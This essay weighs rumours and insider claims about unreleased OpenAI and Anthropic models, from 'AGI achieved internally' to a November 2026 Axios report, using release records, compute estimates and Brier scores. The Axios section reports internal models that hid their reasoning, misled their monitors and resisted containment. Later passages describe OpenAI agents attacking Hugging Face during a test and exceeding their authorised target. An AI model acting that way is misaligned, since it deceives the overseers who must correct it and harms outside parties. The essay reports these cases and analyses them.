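Someone who has used an unreleased model can say whether it exists, while incentives only suggest what a developer might do with a finished one. Since 2023, anonymous accounts, journalists' sources and company executives have made many claims about unreleased work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later events have tested several of the best known. Such a claim can be right that an unreleased model exists but wrong about when the developer finished it or how much better it is than the public ones.

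### "AGI achieved internally"

In September 2023 an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) internally. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The post included no definition of AGI, no date and no description of the system.

Some readers took the claim seriously because of the account's reputation. Jorterder (2023), in *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, asked users of the forum LessWrong to help check the claim because people credited the account with correct predictions. A second post from the same day, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* (2023), concluded that the person behind the account was a credible insider.

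A commenter on the second post was unconvinced, because the account's owner deleted old posts every few months and the supposed successes survived mainly in other people's copies. The commenter compared this to a trick that sports fans use on Twitter. Suppose someone makes 20 predictions, each with a one-in-five chance of coming true, and later deletes the failures. About four will come true, and a new reader will see a perfect record.

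According to the commenter, one prediction credited to the account was that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so it can't be the same model.

Altman first repeated the AGI rumour on Reddit as a joke, then denied it there. His denial is weak evidence, because OpenAI had a commercial reason not to announce AGI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a January 2025 essay, points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could license.

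OpenAI's later releases are better evidence about whether it had AGI in 2023. The best model it released in the following year was o1-preview, which scored about 10 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and was nowhere near able to do most jobs. In late 2024 OpenAI was still struggling to get a satisfactory result from its largest training run. A company that already had AGI would have had little need for either model. The claim as posted was almost certainly false, though someone may have heard about promising research and exaggerated it.

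### Q* and o1-preview

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. On 22 November, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had earlier written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The report linked the letter to a project called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter.

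These sources spoke while the company was in turmoil over why Altman had been dismissed. Anyone who wanted the dispute to seem to be about safety had a motive to stress the danger. But Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak", which made it hard to believe that OpenAI had no such project.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing reasoning technology called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. OpenAI released o1-preview that September. If Reuters was right that Strawberry was Q*, the 2023 reports were correct that OpenAI had found a promising method, though they gave no release date to check. Those reports combined a modest result, in school mathematics, with an extreme fear. o1-preview did not justify the fear, but it did justify some of the excitement, since it scored 7.1 points more than GPT-4o.

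The connection also explains Redwood Research's figure of ten months for how long OpenAI kept o1 secret. According to a footnote, Redwood counted from November 2023, when Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. That is the time from the first public reports of a research project to a product, so it should not count as a release lag. OpenAI still had to turn the method into a working model during those months, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it finished.

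An outsider who concluded from the Q* reports that OpenAI was about to release something much better would have waited most of a year for it, and one who dismissed the reports because GPT-4o was only a small improvement in May 2024 would have been surprised that September.

### The 125-trillion-parameter model

The 125-trillion figure appeared again in an anonymous document that spread online in early 2024. Its author wrote that OpenAI had begun training a model of that size in August 2022, finished in December 2023, and then cancelled the launch because the model cost too much to run. The author claimed this was the model known as both Arrakis and Q*. They presented the document as information they had gathered, and gave readers no way to check whether they had any access to OpenAI.

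The dates conflict with the earlier version of the rumour, in which training ended in October 2022. They also conflict with The Information's reporting that OpenAI began training Arrakis only in spring 2023 and had dropped it by mid-year.

A rough calculation shows how implausible the size is. Training a model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. For 125 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which is very little text for such a large model, that gives

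6 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹³ = 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations

This is 13 times the high estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024. To finish in 16 months at 40% utilisation, OpenAI would have needed about 450,000 H100 chips, and Nvidia did not begin shipping the H100 until autumn 2022.

The document would be easier to defend if the model was sparse, like Arrakis. If a tenth of the parameters were active at a time, the run would have needed about 45,000 H100s. That is within the range Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI would have had to use them for three to five times as long and start before it could buy them.

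The stated reason for the cancellation is the most believable part. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an estimate by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that a model with around 100 trillion parameters might cost customers $3,000 per million output tokens, which few would have paid. But a good reason not to sell a model isn't evidence that the model exists, and the author offered nothing else that outsiders could confirm. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the author may have built the story around a real date.

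### Murati's reassurance

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Few people had better access to those models, but she was also defending OpenAI's policy of releasing its technology to the public early, so she had reason to make the gap sound small.

The free model at the time was GPT-4o. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview to paying users. Its lead over GPT-4o equalled nearly 11 months of progress at the earlier pace.

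Whether Murati was wrong depends on what OpenAI had in June. Its next large model was still in training, since OpenAI had only announced in late May that the run had started. Her description seems fair for ordinary models like GPT-4o. The reasoning research was much further along, but OpenAI has not said when o1-preview became usable. The earliest date from an outside tester is 3 September, when METR got access.

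The size of the gap also varied by task. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it said GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term, because o1-preview could not yet browse the web or handle files. o1-preview was better at mathematics, science and programming. Murati's statement that the gap was "not that far" was probably accurate for the average user but misleading for a mathematician. The phrase is vague enough to cover both cases, which limits how much an outsider could have learned from it.

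### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sold its Claude 3 models in three sizes, with Opus the largest and Sonnet in the middle. After it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised a Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". By October that wording had disappeared from some pages of its website, and Anthropic had released an upgraded Sonnet instead.

A rumour soon spread that the new Sonnet was an intermediate checkpoint from a failed attempt to train Opus. This seems unlikely, because an Opus checkpoint would be as large as the finished Opus and cost about as much to run, while the new Sonnet cost roughly the same to run as the old one.

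#### Two accounts of the same model

In November Bloomberg published a report that is available in full on NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. One source said Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older version, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had removed the wording about 3.5 Opus from its site because it had decided to show only models that were available and benchmarked. In a podcast released that week, Amodei said Anthropic still planned to have a 3.5 Opus. He would not commit to a date, which Willison also noted at the time.

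A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different explanation. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that 3.5 Opus had "performed well" and improved with scale as it should. In the passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, they say Anthropic kept the model to itself and used it to produce training data for Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning. On their account, customers got much of the benefit of Opus at Sonnet's running cost.

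Bloomberg's reporters had spoken to two people familiar with the project. Patel and colleagues were writing for paying subscribers and arguing against the view that larger models no longer brought gains, and their subtitle puts "Failures" in quotation marks. Their claim that a successful Opus was being kept hidden suited that argument, though that does not make the claim false.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* suggests that both explanations could be true, since Anthropic may have found the model too disappointing to sell but useful for training other models. The two descriptions of its performance are also less contradictory than they sound, because scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, given its size and data. A model can match that prediction exactly and still improve less on programming or reasoning than its developer had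 hoped.

Neither account implies a large capability gap. Bloomberg's source compared 3.5 Opus with the "older version", presumably Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had said in June that 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3 Opus. The unreleased model may therefore have been only slightly better than the best Claude model then available, or no better on some tasks.

#### Amodei's denial

In January 2025 Amodei contradicted part of the SemiAnalysis account. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 3.5 Sonnet was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or more ...", and added that this was contrary to some rumours.

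He did not say which version of Sonnet he meant, just as he didn't in his remark about when it was trained. If he meant only the June model, the October upgrade could still have been trained using Opus. But the rumours he was answering were mainly about the upgrade, so a denial that left it out would have been deliberately misleading. His phrase "in any way" also seems to cover both training data and scoring.

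Amodei knew how Anthropic had trained Sonnet, but he also had a reason to deny that a large unreleased model had helped train it. He was comparing Sonnet's training cost, which he put at a few tens of millions of dollars, with DeepSeek's, and using a large teacher model would have made Sonnet look much more expensive. Still, he made a specific factual claim in writing under his own name, while the firm that made the opposing claim did not identify its sources. His denial is more likely to be true than the firm's claim that Opus was used to train Sonnet.

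Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Both reports were probably right that Anthropic had trained the model, and Bloomberg was right that its release was being delayed. Outsiders still don't know what Anthropic used the model for.

### Orion and the hidden GPT-5

In The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero extended the Opus story to OpenAI. He proposed that OpenAI had built GPT-5 and was keeping it private because the model was worth more inside the company than on sale. He described this as "pure speculation" and said he had no leaks or inside information, although he called it a rumour in the essay's title.

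His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic trained a large model, kept it and used it to improve a smaller one.
2. OpenAI faced the same pressures, with about 300 million weekly users to serve and disappointing results from its latest large run.
3. GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 but much smaller. Erdil estimated about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, against the 1.76 trillion that SemiAnalysis gave for GPT-4, and thought it had probably learned from a larger model.
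4. OpenAI therefore probably had a large private teacher as well, which would be GPT-5.

Romero added that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave it a reason to avoid releasing anything that might count as AGI. He thought it plausible that OpenAI would never release GPT-5, since it could keep the model private and still use it to improve its products.

The first step relies on the use of Opus that Amodei denied later that month. The third step is weak even if Erdil was right, because OpenAI could have used GPT-4 to train GPT-4o. GPT-4 was the larger model and had been available to the public since March 2023.

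Understanding AI had raised an economic objection in December. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for the most powerful version of o1, so it evidently thought some customers would pay a lot for a better model. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a large model that performed dramatically better, it could have charged a high price for it. One of Romero's readers made a similar point in the comments.

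#### What happened to Orion

OpenAI did have a large unreleased model when Romero wrote, and journalists had already described it. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training on a model called Orion in September 2024. Two people said that Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes, and they considered it a smaller step up from OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. In late summer it did poorly on programming questions unlike those in its training data, partly because that data included too little programming. OpenAI was putting it through months of post-training and was unlikely to release it before early 2025.

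In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's next release would be GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally", and it came out on 27 February. Bloomberg's sources had been right about the model's existence, its release timing and, broadly, the size of the improvement. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens, so it was willing to sell an expensive model even when the gain was modest.

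The dates also supply a release lag missing from the record. If Orion was the model OpenAI had just begun training in May 2024, the end of training in September fits Epoch AI's estimate of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released Orion about five months later, close to the six months that people often assume. But much of the delay came from OpenAI trying to make a disappointing model good enough to sell, so a long delay can accompany a small gap between released and unreleased capabilities.

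Romero was right that OpenAI had a large, costly model in private, but Bloomberg had already reported this, and OpenAI released the model within two months of his essay. Orion cannot have been the teacher behind GPT-4o, which came out four months before Orion's initial training ended. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5. An even larger model might have existed in secret, but by then nothing in the public record needed such a model to explain it.

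### What an insider's information is worth

Most of these claims are about one model, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has tried to estimate the general advantage of working inside an AI company. In Redwood Research's 2026 post, he compares having a job at a frontier developer, where he would see the private information an employee normally sees, with having a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise know *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful when *n* is about 2.5. He says this is close to the median view of the AI company staff he asked, though he did not run a proper survey.

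This figure measures how much everything an employee learns would help someone trying to make AI go well. It doesn't measure how long a model waits before release or the size of the capability gap. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable part is knowledge of how companies train models to behave safely, and he ranks early knowledge of capabilities below that. A developer could hold a much better model for six months, and the figure might still be small if Shlegeris learned little about safety from it.

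Shlegeris regularly talks to people at frontier developers and hears rumours, including what he takes to be leaks of important secrets. Someone who only reads the news would therefore gain more from joining a company than he would. But an employee sees only one developer's secrets and may be wrong about the others. Shlegeris has heard, for example, that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the reinforcement learning method behind its reasoning models.

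The public can also learn what a model can do long before being able to use it. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using it. Three months later, the model was still not publicly available, which put public access at least four months behind staff access.

Shlegeris expects the information advantage to shrink in the near term, but it could grow sharply if one developer pulls ahead. A two-month advantage would also matter more if progress were faster.

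### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

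The sources described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They said the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills said, however, that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

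Two dozen sources are much better evidence than one anonymous account, but they are not fully independent, because people who work together hear the same internal talks and read the same test results. Someone familiar with a debate about a model may never have used it, and some of the sources were outside the companies. Many also worried that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to speak to a reporter and perhaps to stress the most alarming results.

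#### The companies' replies

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said how much better the internal models were.

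#### Public signs of the gap

Mills offered some public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve many other problems. If the proof holds, it is strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability.

The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had announced the claimed proof only four days before the article. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that he had not said which version of Claude he used and that independent checks were still under way. He had steered the work towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported that James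 Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the result was correct. Even a correct proof would not show how much the unreleased model contributed, because nobody has reported giving a public version of Claude the same six weeks with the same expert.

Mills also cited the July attack on Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The attack shows that unreleased models can be dangerous, but it is poor evidence of how large the gap was in November.

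#### What Amodei confirmed

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly confirmed Mills's reporting. The essay proposed new laws for frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had already taken. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios column, treats the essay as confirming some of what Mills reported.

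Amodei's essay supports the claim that Anthropic was holding models back. Neither Scripps News nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a figure from him for how much better those models were.

Most headlines were about a different delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company did this to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused it. This delay is not evidence of a hidden model, because pretraining had not begun. If anything, it will leave Anthropic with fewer unreleased capabilities a few months later than it would otherwise have had.

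Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, since the company had already told investors about the delay in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The blog also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Those models were only 15 days old on 24 November, when Anthropic may have had a far more powerful one. At the recent average rate, 15 days of progress adds about 0.6 ECI points, so a large gap would mean that Anthropic had been holding a better model for some time, had found a better method, or was improving much faster than before.

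There is therefore good evidence that both companies have unreleased models, and Anthropic's chief executive has confirmed that its releases were on hold. Outsiders cannot test these models or question the people who called them "far more powerful", so they cannot check that judgement.

### Keeping score

| Claim | Was there such a model? | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has AGI (September 2023) | Almost certainly not | No date given | Wrong |
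| Q* (November 2023) | Yes, as research | No release date given | Important method, exaggerated danger |
| 125-trillion-parameter model (early 2024) | Almost certainly not | Wrong | Wrong |
| Murati: labs "not that far ahead" (June 2024) | Not at issue | Not at issue | Fair for ordinary models, doubtful for reasoning |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (November and December 2024) | Probably | Right that it was slipping | Disputed |
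| Orion (November 2024) | Yes | Right | Right |
| Romero's hidden GPT-5 (January 2025) | A large model, already reported | Wrong | No evidence |
| Axios on both companies (November 2026) | Yes | No date given | Unsettled |

Reporters with several sources inside the companies were more accurate than anonymous accounts, and modest claims were more accurate than spectacular ones. But these eight cases can't be used to estimate a success rate for rumours in general, because they are the ones people still discuss. People repeat a correct rumour when the model appears, but usually nothing prompts them to revisit one that came to nothing, and its author may delete it.

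Selective memory can make a poor record look impressive. Suppose 200 rumours about unreleased models circulate and 40 of them (20%) are right. If people remember half of the correct rumours but only 5% of the false ones, they remember 20 correct rumours and 8 false ones, so the success rate appears to be 71%.

Vague rumours also look more accurate over time, because believers can treat later events as confirmation. They could cite the Q* reports as proof of the AGI rumour, and then o1-preview as proof of both, although neither Q* nor o1-preview was AGI. Repetition can also make a rumour look better supported than it is, since many accounts copying one leak can be mistaken for independent sources.

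A fair record of rumours and insider statements would start before anyone knew how they turned out. It would include every claim that met a fixed rule, such as every statement that a developer has a particular unreleased model, made by an account or news outlet on a chosen list. Each entry would include the exact words, the date, the original source and a deadline for judging the claim. Claims too vague to test would stay in the record as untestable, and those still unresolved at the deadline as undecided.

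The record would also have to separate claims that a better model exists from claims about its timing and size. Frontier developers nearly always have a better model in training or testing, so a rumour that one exists deserves almost no credit. A source earns credit only by being more accurate than an outsider's guess based on the usual pace of releases.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, makes that comparison possible. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, with 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the claims. Lower is better. If 40% of a source's claims come true but the source states each with 90% confidence, the average score is

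0.4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.49

An outsider who gave every claim a 40% chance would score 0.24. The source would look well informed whenever one of its claims came true, but its forecasts would still be less accurate than the outsider's.

The Axios report could go into such a record now. One possible test is to compare the best model each company had in private use on 24 November 2026 with its best public model that day. A lead of at least 7 ECI points, about six months of progress at the recent rate, could count as "far more powerful", and a lead under 3 points could count against the claim. The test would require the companies to release those models or publish their scores, and to say when staff began using them.

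## Unreleased models that developers have described

The employees who spoke to Axios called the newest private models far more powerful than the public ones, but gave no score. Developers occasionally describe an unreleased model themselves, with a date and a test result that readers can use to estimate its lead. These descriptions are a biased sample because a company usually talks about a private model when it has an impressive result to announce or a risk to report, so ordinary models waiting for release rarely appear.

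### The olympiad model of July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The model solved five of the six problems, and former medallists who marked its proofs for OpenAI gave it 35 of 42 points. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competitions, had just tested public models on the same problems. The best of them scored about 13 points, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 7.

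OpenAI did not say when it had trained the model or when staff first used it. Altman described the model as research and said the company would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. GPT-5 came out less than three weeks later without that ability. Delaney and Acharya, writing at the end of August, opened with the olympiad model as an example of a system more capable than anything on sale. An outsider who assumed on launch day that GPT-5 was the best model OpenAI had would have been wrong about mathematics.

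OpenAI's lead did not last long. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later and began selling a faster, weaker version of its model in August. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at a university programming contest in September, and that an experimental model, probably its olympiad model, solved the last. DeepSeek released a gold-medal-level model in late November. OpenAI seems never to have sold the olympiad model under its own name, but its public models have long since surpassed it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

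### The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI first mentioned Astra in an August 2026 post about mathematics, which credited ten new results to "an internal version of Astra," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*. Customers began to get Astra on 3 September, so OpenAI had the model to itself for about a month. By then, OpenAI was training a better model.

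The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Agents running on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" found the proof on 5 September, two days after Astra's release began.

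The best measure of the lead comes from a chart that OpenAI published with the proof. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the internal model's highest score as nearly 48% on a selection of open mathematical problems, about three times Astra's best. OpenAI chose the problems and had an incentive to publish a chart on which its new model did well. In a post reproduced by Code Newsletter, it also claimed a broader lead, calling the model "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks", but that description is too vague for outsiders to measure.

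#### Eight days of training

OpenAI wrote that it had been training the model since 28 August. This was most likely when it began reinforcement learning on a model it had already pretrained, because pretraining a frontier model takes months and OpenAI had a much better model than Astra within eight days. It had noticed the jump in performance by 1 September. OpenAI had also held back a large reinforcement learning run for safety reasons and restarted it on 28 August, and the two are probably the same run.

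The model was still training when the agents found the proof, so OpenAI had no finished model to withhold. OpenAI had switched the agents to a newer checkpoint partway through. It said it planned to study the model and make "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress".

#### Money, hints and human help

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. Across all the problems they tried, OpenAI's agents produced around 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that these would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The 130 billion tokens used on the Navier–Stokes problem would cost $6.5 million. Hardly any customer has spent that much on one question, so the proof alone is not enough to tell whether the model was better or the budget was bigger. The chart is stronger evidence because it compares two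 models on the same problems.

People also helped direct the search. OpenAI began the work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. When its agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. Staff then used Codex to gather the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

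The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had worked on such problems with Claude and Codex for almost a year, and the OpenAI model they mainly used was the public GPT-5.6 Sol. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that their result came first. Because two experts reached a related result with largely public tools, the private model's advantage looks smaller than the problem's fame suggests. OpenAI says nobody looked at their work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models.

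#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, which was still unreleased (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors. In late November Engadget still expected confirmation of the October results to take some time.

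The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the capability gap because it depends on how many problems OpenAI tried and how much computation it spent on each. A fair comparison would give Astra the same problems and the same amount of computation. The Navier–Stokes proof has a similar status to the October results. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that mathematicians told AFP the proof appears correct, but that they have not fully vetted it.

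### The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made his own announcement on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, in about 175,000 files, and said its full length was more than 250,000 pages. He said it also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader conjecture that many other results depend on.

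In *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. A successful run of the code shows that each step follows from the one before, but according to International Business Times, experts must still confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions.

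The proof is very probably correct, given the computer checks and James Maynard's near-certainty, but it has not been peer reviewed or published in a journal. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, had seen only the announcement when he spoke to AFP. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the claim. Its prize requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

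It is less clear how far the model was ahead of the public ones. Alpöge did not name its version. The work took six weeks, so it began around 9 October, a month before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Alpöge could have started with a private model that had a public equivalent by the time he finished.

An earlier, smaller result has a clearer origin. Gulf News reported that in August Anthropic itself said an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis, but stressed that Claude had not proved the hypothesis.

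### Leads outside mathematics

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using in February 2026, is the best-documented case of a broad lead. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, the best Claude then on sale, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Its estimate for Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. METR's tests can't reliably measure beyond that length, so the true lead may be larger.

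Rivals took months to catch up. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi judged from OpenAI's June system card that GPT-5.6 Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 "but still short of Mythos". He had not used Sol when he wrote this, and OpenAI's system cards contain fewer tests than Anthropic's. Sol also scored higher than Mythos on one programming test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 92% to 88%. If thezvi was right, Mythos had a general lead that lasted at least four months. At the recent rate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises nearly 5 points in four months.

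Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and Redwood Research wrote that the company did not plan to release it. In June Anthropic published a system card for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

#### Model 2

Two months later, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that staff were already using an internal system, Model 2, that was better than Mythos 5. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so Model 2 failed about a quarter less often. Anthropic called this a step forward, but a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

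Anthropic withheld Model 2 because the company had not finished its usual pre-release tests. The model had passed the checks it had been given and showed no new warning signs. Gizchina concluded that it was "not coming out anytime soon", but unfinished testing doesn't imply a long delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two weeks after the article. Model 2 may have been that model, a later one, or one that never reached customers.

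#### The model in the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the incident revealed an unreleased model other than Astra. OpenAI officials said Astra had no part in the incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. They also called Astra significantly more capable than Sol, the best public OpenAI model at the time. Neither statement shows how the model in the incident compared with Astra or Sol.

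The break-in is weak evidence that this model was far ahead, because a model's tendency to exceed its instructions does not always reflect its capability. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. Sol, without its normal safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and the more capable Astra did so in none.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Several of these leads come from tests that the developer chose. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that applies to every model it has pretrained since GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should share this measure and use it to agree on limits to development.

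The measure is log-perplexity. A pretrained model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the model gives the correct token probability p, it receives a penalty of −ln p, which is small when p is close to 1. Log-perplexity is the average penalty over the whole text:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own internal code, and a lower number means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot that the models do not see in training.

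With natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure, the figures convert into the probability that a model typically gives the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean):

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's unnamed model behind the mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% |
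| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The average penalty per token is 0.15 lower for the newer 0.76 model than for GPT-4. Over 100 tokens of typical test code, the difference adds up to 15, so the newer model assigns the correct passage a probability e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as high as GPT-4 does.

Microsoft published its own figure after Pachocki's essay. OpenAI had let it use the same test text, and the two companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft as saying that MAI-2 Base was "in the same ballpark" as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts Sol at roughly 0.82. The step from there to 0.76 is about three-quarters as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

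#### A flat stretch and a steep one

Pachocki's essay includes a chart of log-perplexity for OpenAI's models. thezvi reads it as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the models differed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Log-perplexity then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and the chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model.

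Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its later models would look worse than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries more generally that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small.

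Even so, the flat stretch is a strong reason not to treat log-perplexity as a measure of the capability gap. GPT-5 falls within that stretch, yet it scores 24 ECI points higher than GPT-4. Most of that gain must have come from post-training, which log-perplexity leaves out. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity.

The figures can also understate progress when log-perplexity is already low. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor.

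#### What the figures imply about the gap

Pachocki does not name the model at 0.76. It may have been an early version of Astra, which customers had by September, or the Navier–Stokes model, which was still private in October. The essay therefore gives a level of pretraining at which striking mathematical results began, but not when the public got a model of that level.

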